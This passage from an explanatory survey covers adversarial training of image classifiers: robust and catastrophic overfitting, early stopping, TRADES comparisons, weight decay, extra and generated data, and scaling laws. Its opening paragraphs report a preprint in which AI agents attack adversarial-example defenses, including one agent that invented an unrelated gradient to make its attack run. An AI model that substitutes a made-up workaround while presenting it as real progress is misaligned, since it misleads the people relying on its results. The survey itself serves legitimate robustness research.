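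The success criterion makes the percentages harder to interpret. Under AutoAttack, the contest network's accuracy falls from 87.14% to 44.04%, which is 50.5% of its clean accuracy. A slightly stronger attack would count as breaking it, even though its robustness claim has held up. TRADES keeps about 63% of its clean accuracy and would probably survive any attack. If the collection includes networks like TRADES, even a perfect attacker would not reach 100%, and a 37% success rate across all implementations would be a higher rate among those that can be broken. The researchers also warn that they may have used poor settings for some defenses, so breaking their copy does not prove that the original is broken.

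The preprint splits the task into four steps and reports where an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got stuck. The agent turned 31 of the 51 implementations into a usable classifier, made 22 of those differentiable, got a one-step attack to work on 13, and extended it to PGD on 11. In one case, it made up a gradient for a component that had none, using the sum of the pixel values, which had nothing to do with the defense. It never found a proper fix for obfuscated gradients. None of the models in the preprint broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

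Many of these failures were ordinary programming problems, which better coding models should overcome. Difficulty with obfuscated gradients matters more to the dispute, because Tramèr and colleagues thought no tool could replace the skill of recognizing and repairing them. During training, the models may also have seen published attacks on some of the defenses. The preprint gives this little weight because success rates were low and giving an agent the earlier attack paper did not help much. That argument is weaker for later models that succeed more often and may make better use of what they have read.

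As of 28 March 2026, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the project's page of run logs, listed no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025. The 37% therefore reflects what agents could do in 2025 and probably understates what newer ones can do, given how much the real-code figure rose between the two Claude models. In 2026, work under the name Claudini went further by using agents to design new attack algorithms.

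## Robust overfitting and early stopping

An attack measures how robust a trained network is, but it can't show how robust the network would have been if training had ended sooner. This matters in adversarial training because robust accuracy on new images often peaks partway through and then falls, which Rice and colleagues called robust overfitting.

Overfitting means that a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. Large neural networks with ordinary training show surprisingly little of it. They can reach zero error on their training images and still improve on new ones, so researchers usually train for as long as they can and keep the final network. In adversarial training, doing this can lose a large part of the network's robustness.

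### The dip after the first decay

Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a wide residual network, a common design for image classification. They trained it for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. For each batch of 128 images, they ran ten PGD steps of size 2/255 within the budget of 8/255. They started the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150.

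Shortly after the first of these drops, the robust test error fell to 43.2%. It then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while the robust error on the training images kept falling. Further training therefore made the network 8.2 points worse under attack. Clean test error fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) to 13.4% at the end, so someone who watched only clean accuracy would have missed the loss of robustness.

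Because the timing suggested that the sudden drop in the learning rate might cause robust overfitting, the team tried four schedules that changed the rate more gradually. All four led to robust overfitting, and none produced a checkpoint as good as the best one from the abrupt schedule. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the robust error started to rise before the learning rate dropped, probably because the initial rate of 0.01 was already low enough for overfitting.

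Robust overfitting appears even when training and testing use the same attack, so a weak training attack doesn't explain it. This distinguishes it from catastrophic overfitting, in which networks trained on one-step examples can suddenly lose all resistance to PGD. A stronger attack on the training images exposes catastrophic overfitting, but robust overfitting shows no sign of a problem on those images. One-step training that avoided catastrophic overfitting still led to robust overfitting, with robust test error rising from 53.7% to 59.8%.

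### Other datasets and distances

The table gives robust test error under PGD. The "best" column is the lowest error of any checkpoint, and the "final" column is the average error over the last five epochs. Euclidean distance (the ℓ2 norm) is the square root of the summed squared changes to all pixel values.

| Dataset | Distance and budget | Best | Final | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Max norm, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
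| SVHN | Euclidean, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Max norm, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Max norm, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Euclidean, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | Max norm, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, budget unclear | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows look the most dramatic but need the most care, because Rice and colleagues started from two released networks that were already robust and continued training them. In the max-norm case, this first reduced the robust error from 66.4% to 62.7%, then made it much worse. The released network had therefore not yet overfitted, and the 22.8-point gap arose during the additional training. The final error was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 8.87 points over the last five epochs.

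The paper gives three different budgets for the Euclidean ImageNet run: 76/255, 128/255 and 3. The most plausible is 3, because the attack took steps of size 0.5, and a single step would exceed 76/255.

### The TRADES loss

These results changed how one could read the success of TRADES, the best-known of the newer training methods. Plain PGD training uses only the altered image, while TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues, separates accuracy from stability. For an image x with label y it minimizes

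CE( f(x), y ) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ),

where f gives the class probabilities and δ ranges over all changes within the budget. CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the clean one, and is zero when they are identical. The weight β sets how much clean accuracy the trainer will give up for stability. Zhang and colleagues used β = 6 for their main CIFAR-10 result.

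Suppose there are two classes and a network gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 on the clean image and 0.5 under attack. The cross-entropy is 0.22 and the divergence is 0.19, so the TRADES loss is 0.22 + 6 × 0.19, or about 1.38. A less confident network that gives 0.6 and 0.55 has a loss of only 0.54, because the attack barely changes its prediction. The second network also has a lower loss under plain PGD training, but only slightly, at 0.60 compared with 0.69.

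### The comparison with TRADES

The 43.2% for early-stopped PGD training and the 43.4% reported for TRADES come from different attacks, because Rice and colleagues used a slightly stronger version of PGD than the one in the TRADES code. They also retrained TRADES from its public code, which allows a comparison under each attack:

| Checkpoint and attack | Plain PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
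| Best checkpoint, TRADES's own attack | 42.3% | 43.4% reported, 44.1% retrained |
| Best checkpoint, stronger attack | 43.2% | 45.0% |
| End of training, stronger attack | 51.4% | 50.6% |

Under the same attack, the older method does better than the headline suggests, leading the reported TRADES result by 1.1 points and the retrained network by 1.8. Its clean error at the best checkpoint is also lower (13.9% versus 15.9% for TRADES), so it did not gain robustness by giving up clean accuracy.

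TRADES also depended on early stopping. When the team trained it to the end on the longer schedule of Mądry and colleagues, its error rose by 5.6 points. The schedule in the TRADES paper runs for 100 epochs, with the first learning-rate drop at epoch 75, but the public code stops after 76 epochs, one epoch after the drop. When the team retrained TRADES on the 100-epoch schedule, this was the best point to stop.

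TRADES's eight-point lead shrinks to 0.8 points when both methods train to the end, and TRADES trails by 1.8 points when both stop at their best checkpoints.

The safer conclusion from these small differences is that the TRADES penalty brought no visible gain in robustness once both methods could stop early. The differences don't establish that plain training is better, because the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs for the best checkpoints, and another random start could change either figure.

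### Choosing a checkpoint without the test images

The team chose the best checkpoints in these comparisons by their error on the test images, which are supposed to stand for unseen data. If a researcher tries 200 checkpoints on the test images and reports the lowest error, some of the apparent quality may be luck on those images. According to Rice and colleagues, the reported TRADES result has the same flaw, so the comparison was still even.

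The remedy is to hold out some training images as a validation set. After each epoch, the researcher attacks these images with PGD, records the robust error, and saves the network if the error is the lowest so far. The researcher uses the test images only once, at the end, to evaluate the saved network. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and trained a ResNet-18, which is smaller than the wide network. The checkpoint they selected using the validation images had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error.

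Choosing the checkpoint on the validation set rather than the test set therefore raised the error by only 0.2 points. With 1,000 validation images, a measured error of 47% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is precise enough to avoid checkpoints from after the late eight-point rise in error, but not to rank two methods that differ by one point. On the 10,000-image test set, the standard error is about 0.5 points.

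### Regularizers and extra data

Early stopping is a crude remedy for overfitting, and Rice and colleagues tested whether more refined ones would do better. They trained the ResNet-18 with several standard methods, each at a range of strengths. ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularization penalize large weights, cutout hides a square patch of every training image, and mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. The table shows the robust test error for each method at its best setting.

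| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% (selected checkpoint) |
| ℓ1 regularization | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 regularization | 46.4% | 55.2% or 51.4% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra unlabeled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

The ℓ2 row contains misprints that also appear in the published conference version. It lists a final error of 55.2%, a best error of 46.4% and a difference of 55.2, which should be 8.8 given those errors. A fuller table in the preprint's appendix lists a difference of 8.8 but a final error of 51.4%, which would make the difference 5.0. Rice and colleagues call ℓ2 the best explicit regularizer, which would be true at 51.4% but not at 55.2%, because ℓ1 reached 53.0%. The penalty strength in the text also differs by a factor of ten from the one in a figure caption. These discrepancies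 don't affect the conclusion, since either final error is well above the 46.9% from early stopping.

Weak versions of these methods did not prevent the late rise, and strong versions restricted the network so much that it also did badly on its training images. Mixup came closest to stopping the rise, but its clean error at the end of training was 23.3%, compared with 18.2% for early stopping. Combining any of the first four methods with early stopping improved the best checkpoint by at most 0.4 points over early stopping alone.

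Extra data was the exception. An ordinary classifier labeled 500,000 additional images, and each training batch contained equal numbers of these and of CIFAR-10 images. Robust test error then showed no severe upward trend, but it varied by almost ten points from epoch to epoch, even after the training error had levelled off. The average over the last epochs was 47.1%, no better than early stopping without the extra images, but the best checkpoint reached 40.2%, a gain of 6.5 points. Choosing a checkpoint was therefore still essential, because training could otherwise end on an epoch with high robust error.

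The 40.2% figure comes from a checkpoint chosen on the test set, and the paper gives no figure for one chosen on held-out images. However, the swings between checkpoints are far larger than the sampling error of 10,000 test images, so the good checkpoints really are better, and it should be possible to find one with a validation set.

### How far "virtually all" reaches

Rice and colleagues write in the published paper's abstract that early stopping can match the gains of "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements" on adversarial training. They cite four works for this in the introduction, but their experiments cover only one of them, TRADES.

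For the other three, the evidence is indirect:

- The early-stopped ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of 53.3%, so plain training beats even the 50% originally claimed for ME-Net with adversarial training.
- For logit pairing, the citation is to the critical study by Mosbach and colleagues, which left early stopping almost no gain to match.
- Feature denoising adds layers that filter noise inside the network. The team did not retrain it, so its gain remains untested.

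The claim is also limited to "algorithmic" improvements. Early stopping did not match the gain from extra data, as the team acknowledged. The claim is well supported for TRADES and plausible for ME-Net and logit pairing, but "virtually all" goes beyond what the experiments tested.

All the robust errors in the paper come from PGD or its one-step version. A stronger attack might lower one method's accuracy more than the other's and change the ranking. Croce and Hein's results make this unlikely for TRADES. Its error under AutoAttack is 46.92%, about 3.5 points above the reported figure, and the older contest network's accuracy fell three points when they moved from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack. If the early-stopped baseline's error rose three or four points from 42.3%, it would be between 45.3% and 46.3%, still slightly below that of TRADES. This estimate is based on similar networks, though,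 and the actual increase could differ.

More recent measurements suggest that the late decline is not an artifact of PGD. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the best and last checkpoints of a wide network trained with stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy fell from 44.11% to 37.23% under Auto-PGD, the attack with the self-adjusting step size. It fell from 46.53% to 38.68% under 100 steps of PGD, and from 46.35% to 39.34% under 100 steps of an attack by Carlini and Wagner. Accuracy at a given checkpoint varies by two or three points across the three attacks, but the last checkpoint is about seven or eight points worse than the best under each of them.

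### Why it happens

Rice and colleagues varied the network's width to test whether robust overfitting occurs because the network is large enough to memorize its training images. The largest network, twice the usual width, had a lower robust error than the usual one at both the best checkpoint (41.8% compared with 43.2%) and the final checkpoint (48.8% compared with 51.4%). Yet every width they tried showed a clear gap between the best and final checkpoints. This is puzzling because longer training and greater width can both be seen as making a model more complex, but greater width reduced robust error while longer training increased it. The team concluded that neither classical statistics nor the newer theory of large networks fully explains robust overfitting.

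Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose a more specific explanation in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. They distinguish features that belong to one class from features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They hypothesize that the network learns both kinds early on, because both reduce the loss while it is still high. Later, the shared features make the loss harder to reduce, because wheels in a picture of a car also raise the score for "truck", to which the training label assigns no probability. The network therefore relies more on class-specific features to lower the training loss further, even though shared ones would help it on new images.

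To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose that the classes are car, truck and frog, and that a network has four units of weight for recognizing a car. If it puts two on wheels and two on the shape of the roof, a car gets the logits (4, 2, 0), because wheels also count towards truck, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.14. If it puts all four on the roof, the logits are (4, 0, 0) and the loss falls to 0.04, so training favours the roof. If an attacker then hides the roof in a new picture, the network that uses wheels still outputs (2, 2, 0), which makes frog unlikely, while the network that uses only the roof outputs (0, 0, 0), which gives all three classes equal probability.

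To look for this in real networks, Wei and colleagues measured how much the network's evidence for one class resembles its evidence for another. In the last layer, the logit for class i is a sum of terms gⱼ(x)·Wᵢⱼ, where gⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j in the image and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of that feature for class i. The list of these terms, averaged over altered test images from class i, forms a vector Aᵢ. The similarity between classes i and j is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

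C(i, j) = Aᵢ · Aⱼ / ( ‖Aᵢ‖ ‖Aⱼ‖ ),

and the total over all pairs of different classes, with negative values counted as zero, gives a score for the whole network. A high score means that the classes share many features.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs reached its peak robust test accuracy at epoch 108. The sharing score rose between epoch 70 and the peak, then fell substantially by the end. The same pattern held for other networks, datasets and distances. The best and last checkpoints were also compared on images that only the best one classified correctly under attack. On a picture of a car, the best checkpoint relied on most of the vehicle, including the wheel, while the last one relied only on the curved roof.

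Two further observations fit the hypothesis. First, robust overfitting is mild at a budget of 2/255 and gets worse as the budget grows to 8/255. Wei and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model that a larger budget makes the network more likely to stop using shared features. Second, robust overfitting is milder when the network is trained on soft labels, which spread probability over several classes. One source of soft labels is knowledge distillation, in which a second network, the teacher, supplies the probabilities. The teacher can label a picture as mostly car and a little truck, which removes the penalty for using wheels, a feature both classes share. With distillation, the best and last checkpoints had almost the same sharing score.

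The evidence is suggestive but mostly correlational. The sharing score and robust accuracy fall together, and some third change in the network could cause both. Wei and colleagues themselves attribute part of the decline to memorization, since late in training the network also memorizes individual images together with their altered versions.

One rival explanation is that a network that trains long enough learns label noise, because an altered image keeps its original label even though the change may have made that label a poorer fit. If so, larger changes would make the labels worse, and soft labels would do less harm. The account based on shared features leads to the same predictions, so neither the effect of the budget nor the success of distillation can distinguish the two. Another line of work examines differences in loss between individual training images.

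### Methods said to remove it

Since 2020, researchers have proposed several ways to prevent the late decline in robust accuracy instead of stopping training before it. These methods include soft labels, stronger data augmentation, and training that favours flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Wei and colleagues cite an increase in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48% for soft-label methods such as distillation.

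This seven-point gain needs the same scrutiny as the one from TRADES, because it is smaller than the 8.2 points that Rice and colleagues gained on the wide network by stopping early. If the 41% was measured at the end of training, early stopping could account for most of the difference. A method that prevents overfitting has to beat the baseline's best checkpoint, because anyone can select that checkpoint using a few held-out images.

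Yan and colleagues' results allow this comparison for the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights along the gradient. AdamW rescales the step separately for each weight. Muon, a newer optimizer popular for training large models, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the update to have about the same size in every direction. SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) first shifts the weights to a nearby point where the loss is higher and computes the update there, which steers training towards flat regions of the loss.

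The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under Auto-PGD, first at the best checkpoint and then at the end of 100 epochs. The two wide networks have 48 and 193 million weights. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 45.81%, 41.73% | 39.64%, 38.63% | 43.86%, 43.68% | Not tested |
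| Wide network, 48 million | 44.11%, 37.23% | 42.47%, 41.38% | 46.71%, 43.81% | 46.08%, 46.20% |
| Wide network, 193 million | 41.12%, 39.17% | 42.59%, 40.91% | 46.58%, 46.76% | Not tested |
| ViT-B | 30.97%, 26.15% | 12.12%, 12.93% | 30.36%, 19.93% | 28.08%, 28.52% |

SAM shows no late decline on either network. It beats early-stopped SGD by about two points on the wide network but trails it by almost three points on the transformer, so a method can remove robust overfitting and still do worse than early stopping. SAM also needs two gradient computations per update. Muon has almost no decline on two of the networks but loses more than ten points on the transformer.

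Muon's lead over SGD on the wide networks may be partly due to a weak baseline. SGD gets worse as the networks get larger, whereas Rice and colleagues found that a wide network had a robust error about 3.5 points lower than a ResNet-18. A likely reason is the initial learning rate of 1.0, since raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 in the earlier study increased the best robust error from 46.7% to 51.0%. The theory in the Muon paper doesn't resolve this either, because the upper limit it proves on the size of the weight matrices is about 2,200, while the measured values lie between 1 and 55.

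Yan and colleagues report the same three figures (44.11%, 42.47% and 46.71%) for the smaller wide network under both Auto-PGD and AutoAttack. The full AutoAttack suite normally fools at least a few more images than Auto-PGD alone, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.

The study's evidence for early stopping is more convincing. Yan and colleagues also trained networks against two kinds of change at once, one limited in the max norm and the other in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. With Muon on the largest network, clean accuracy rose from 76.41% at the best checkpoint to 86.51% at the end, while robust accuracy fell only from 39.99% to 37.87% in the max norm but from 47.68% to 11.10% in the ℓ1 norm. A researcher who followed clean accuracy would have chosen the last checkpoint, and one who followed max-norm accuracy would have seen little reason not to. Yan and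 colleagues therefore recommend selecting the checkpoint by its union robust accuracy on validation images, which is the share of images the network classifies correctly under every kind of attack in the threat model.

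## Tuning, data and model size: which gains remain

The stopping point is one of many training choices that differ between papers. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings of 21 papers that apply adversarial training to CIFAR-10. Learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs, and batch sizes from 32 to 256 images. Only two of the papers stopped training early. Most of the 21 presented a new method, so a reader could easily credit the method with a gain that came from the training settings.

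### Weight decay

The most important of these settings was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Four papers set it to 0.0001, nine to 0.0002 and eight to 0.0005. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128 images, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by about 0.4% per epoch at the lowest value and about 2% at the highest.

Pang and colleagues trained the same wide network with each value, using plain PGD training and keeping the best checkpoint:

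| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

If a researcher trained a new method with a weight decay of 0.0005 and the baseline with 0.0001, the new method would appear almost six points better under AutoAttack even if the method itself added no robustness. Clean accuracy hardly changes, so checking it wouldn't reveal the problem. Low weight decay also makes robust overfitting start sooner, but this doesn't explain the whole gap. In experiments that lowered the learning rate before overfitting began, the networks with low weight decay were still less robust.

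Comparisons between batch sizes can be misleading in the same way. Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 images lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%, but raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back to 55.49%. Most other settings mattered less. Label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes, added half a point to one point.

Some methods stop the training attack early on each image so that the network sees easier examples. On a ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.52%. It lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 points under PGD and 1.9 points under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have understated the drop.

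### TRADES with equal settings

Weight decay also complicates the finding that early-stopped PGD training matches TRADES. Rice and colleagues used 0.0005, while the public TRADES code uses 0.0002, so this time PGD training probably had the better setting. With 0.0005 for both, Pang and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 53.83% for TRADES and 52.19% for plain PGD training, though TRADES's clean accuracy was two points lower. On a network twice as wide, TRADES led by about one point under AutoAttack.

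The change also moved TRADES up the public list of AutoAttack results. Among networks trained without extra data, two retuned TRADES networks ranked first and second at 8/255, with 54.39% and 53.94%. The next three had 53.74%, 53.51% and 53.42%, and the last of these used plain PGD training with early stopping. These gaps are small enough that changing a single setting can reorder the list.

The new ranking also compares methods at different settings. Pang and colleagues retuned TRADES but took the other results from released networks, and at least two of the methods that TRADES overtook had used a weight decay of 0.0002. Those methods might have gained just as much from the same change.

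### One gradient step from a random start

A good baseline is easier to demand if training it takes little compute. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) replaced the several PGD steps of adversarial training with a single step of the fast gradient sign method from a random start. For each image, the method chooses a random change within the budget, takes one step along the sign of the gradient, and clips the result back to the budget. Earlier attempts to train on one-step examples had mostly started from the original image and failed.

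They also borrowed two techniques from a competition in fast training: a learning rate that rises from zero to a maximum and then falls back, and arithmetic at lower numerical precision. The table shows CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with training times on a single graphics card.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
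| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven PGD steps, with the same speed-ups | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |
| Seven PGD steps, as in 2017 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 |

Wong and colleagues describe the one-step method as just as effective as PGD training. That holds against the 2017 figure of 45.80%, which comes from a different network and a weaker test, but PGD training with the same speed-ups is 4.6 points more robust than the one-step method. Like many claims for new defenses, their comparison with the 2017 result is weak because most of the apparent advantage comes from better general training. The speed-ups and the smaller network together made PGD training 72 times faster, and replacing seven steps with one sped up training by a further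 factor of less than six.

The one-step networks really are robust, though. On MNIST, a proof method gave the exact robust accuracy of two small networks at a budget of 0.1 as 96.8% for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD training, so hidden gradients can't explain the result. On CIFAR-10, Talluri lists the fast method's RobustBench score as 43.21%, less than one point below the contest network, which took more than three days to train.

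### Catastrophic overfitting

The two rows with 0.00% are cases of catastrophic overfitting. The network's accuracy under PGD collapses, often to zero and within a couple of epochs, even on its training images. Its accuracy on one-step examples stays high, so a researcher who tests only with the training attack will not notice the collapse.

Wong and colleagues suspected that the training examples were too uniform. A full step from the original image changes nearly every pixel value by exactly +8 or −8, so the network can learn to resist those changes and remain vulnerable to smaller ones. The changes that PGD finds in a collapsed network do tend to lie further inside the budget.

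*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this explanation. It attributes the benefit of a random start to a shorter average change, because the gradient at the starting point predicts the loss better over a shorter distance. With a random start and a step of 10/255, the typical change is, by calculation, about 11% shorter than one that uses the whole budget for every pixel. With a step of 16/255, the setting at which training collapsed, every value reaches the edge of the budget wherever it started, so the random start does not shorten the change.

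The random start stops working when the perturbation budget grows, as we would expect if it only improves an approximation. At 16/255, one-step training reached 22.24% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

Early stopping partly helps here too. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran five PGD steps on one batch of training images and stopped training when accuracy dropped sharply. This restored robust accuracy to 38.86% for training from the original image and 40.38% for the 16/255 step, though clean accuracy was only about 71% in both cases.

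Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links the onset of the collapse in one-step training to abnormal training examples, on which the attack lowers the loss it is meant to raise. Suppressing these examples can prevent the collapse. Lin also argues that in ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting, the network memorizes particular training patterns too strongly. If so, a remedy for one might help with the others. These results make one-step training more dependable, but they don't raise the best robust accuracy that multi-step training can reach.

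### Loss, size and weight averaging

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, studied how much careful choices could improve adversarial training. They trained more than 150 robust networks, changing one ingredient at a time. Their baseline was plain PGD training with a weight decay of 0.0005, stopped early using 1,024 held-out images. They tested the networks with Auto-PGD combined with another strong gradient attack. A network with 36 million weights averaged 50.80% robust accuracy over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so gains of a point or more are unlikely to be noise.

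Replacing the plain loss with TRADES added 1.1 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by about two. But raising the perturbation budget in training from 8/255 to 9.6/255, while still testing at 8/255, brought the plain loss within 0.1 points of TRADES. A large part of the TRADES advantage may therefore come from trading clean accuracy for robustness, which the older method can also do with a larger training budget.

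MART, another new loss, handles already misclassified images differently from the rest. It matched TRADES without extra data but fell behind it with extra data. One large MART network had 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under the stronger attacks, so the PGD result alone would have suggested a major advance.

Weight averaging gave a larger gain than TRADES without changing the loss at all. Alongside the weights θ that training updates, the method keeps a running average θ′:

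θ′ ← τ θ′ + (1 − τ) θ.

With τ = 0.995, an update from 200 steps ago has about 37% of the influence of the latest one. Testing uses the averaged weights, while training continues from θ. Averaging added 1.4 points. It also smoothed out late changes in training, which kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs and made the exact choice of checkpoint less important.

The usual activation function sets negative values to zero. Replacing it with a smooth one, SiLU, added 0.8 points, but other smooth functions did not help consistently. Larger networks helped more. A network with 186 million weights reached 52.91% with plain training.

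Gowal and colleagues then combined TRADES, averaging and SiLU. In a network with 186 million weights, the combination raised robust accuracy from 52.91% to 56.82%. Increasing the size to 267 million weights added only 0.3 points. The largest network reached 57.20% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.74% for the previous best without extra data.

Adversarial weight perturbation, introduced in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss and trains the network to tolerate the shift. According to *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022), the method's gain comes mainly from suppressing robust overfitting. Small shifts improved the best checkpoint somewhat, but large ones made it clearly worse. Early stopping can therefore provide most of the gain.

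### Collected images

Extra data improved robust accuracy much more than any change of loss did. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 machine-labeled pictures from a large web collection to CIFAR-10. When Gowal and colleagues added these pictures to the training data for their 36-million-weight baseline, its robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 58.41%.

Both the choice and the number of additional images affected the result. A different set of 500,000, selected with another classifier, gave 59.12%. Using only 200,000 gave 57.29%. Using a million gave 58.89%, slightly less than with 500,000, probably because the extra images resembled the ten classes less. Training on three labeled images for every seven unlabeled ones, instead of equal numbers, added almost a percentage point. With all the improvements together, the largest network reached 65.88% under AutoAttack.

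If a new method is trained on extra images and its baseline on CIFAR-10 alone, the extra data would give the new method an advantage of seven or eight points that could be mistaken for the effect of the method itself. RobustBench records whether each network was trained with additional data, which makes this mistake easier to avoid.

### Generated images and scaling

From 2021, several groups, including Rebuffi and colleagues, trained on generated images instead of collected ones, which allowed datasets of up to 50 million images. In 2023, Wang and colleagues showed that better image generators lead to more robust networks, and reached 70.69% robust accuracy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) started from this network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* and studied how much more robustness could come from scale.

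The network from 2023 had the same design and 267 million weights as the largest ones from 2020. Its training recipe, as adopted by Bartoldson and colleagues, includes TRADES and weight averaging. The three results for this design are therefore unusually easy to compare: 57.20% with CIFAR-10 alone, 65.88% with 500,000 collected images and 70.69% with generated images. The training schedules differ, but most of the 13-point rise must come from the data and the longer training that more data allows.

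Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million weights, on images from seven generators. They measured a generator's quality by its FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is lower for better generators. They fitted the loss under attack with a formula like

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Both B and E depend on image quality, because poor images help less and leave a higher floor.

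The fit implied that the 2023 network was too large for its amount of data. With the same training compute, a network of 79 million weights trained on more images reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher than the 2023 network at less than a third of its size. A larger network, trained with much more compute on 500 million samples, reached 73.71%, which is still the highest result on RobustBench. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%, so the method can work without the original photographs in the final training.

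The same formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the compute of the record network. Extrapolating this far beyond the data is uncertain, but three ways of fitting the data gave similar results within the measured range.

To find out why the curve flattens, the team showed people the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong under AutoAttack. The participants judged 727 of these invalid because the altered image either no longer clearly showed its labeled class or showed a different one. Assuming people would correctly classify every image the network got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid images, the record network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

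This casts doubt on the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a picture shows. However, the study had only three human participants, all members of the research team, and it did not use images designed to fool people. The 90% figure is a rough estimate, but it is easier to accept that invalid images exist, since anyone can look at the examples.

### Dividing up the rise

The table lists the separate gains on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each row mainly changes the named ingredient, though some rows also use a different training schedule.

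| Ingredient | Change | Robust accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 | 46.43% to 52.19% | 5.8 |
| Loss | Plain PGD training to TRADES | 50.80% to 51.91% | 1.1 |
| Averaging | Running average of the weights | 50.80% to 52.21% | 1.4 |
| Model size | 36 to 186 million weights | 50.80% to 52.91% | 2.1 |
| Data | 500,000 collected images | 50.80% to 58.41% | 7.6 |
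| Data | Collected to generated images | 65.88% to 70.69% | 4.8 |
| Size and data | Smaller network, more images, same compute | 70.69% to 71.59% | 0.9 |
| Size and data | Larger network, more images, more compute | 71.59% to 73.71% | 2.1 |

The first row comes from Pang and colleagues, the next four from Gowal and colleagues, and the last two from Bartoldson and colleagues. The row on generated images combines results from two teams.

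The gains in the column shouldn't be added together, because four rows start from the same baseline of 50.80% and a gain on a small network may shrink or grow on a large one. That baseline already included the better weight decay and early stopping, so the four gains come on top of the gain in the first row. The tests also differ slightly, because Gowal and colleagues used their own combination of attacks for the separate experiments. On two released networks, its results were within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's, a difference too small to affect the comparison.

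Plain PGD training was clearly underrated. The 2017 contest network has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a wide network of similar size, trained with the same basic method but with better weight decay and early stopping, has 52.19%. Researchers who compared their methods with the older figure therefore overstated their gains over well-tuned PGD training by about eight points.

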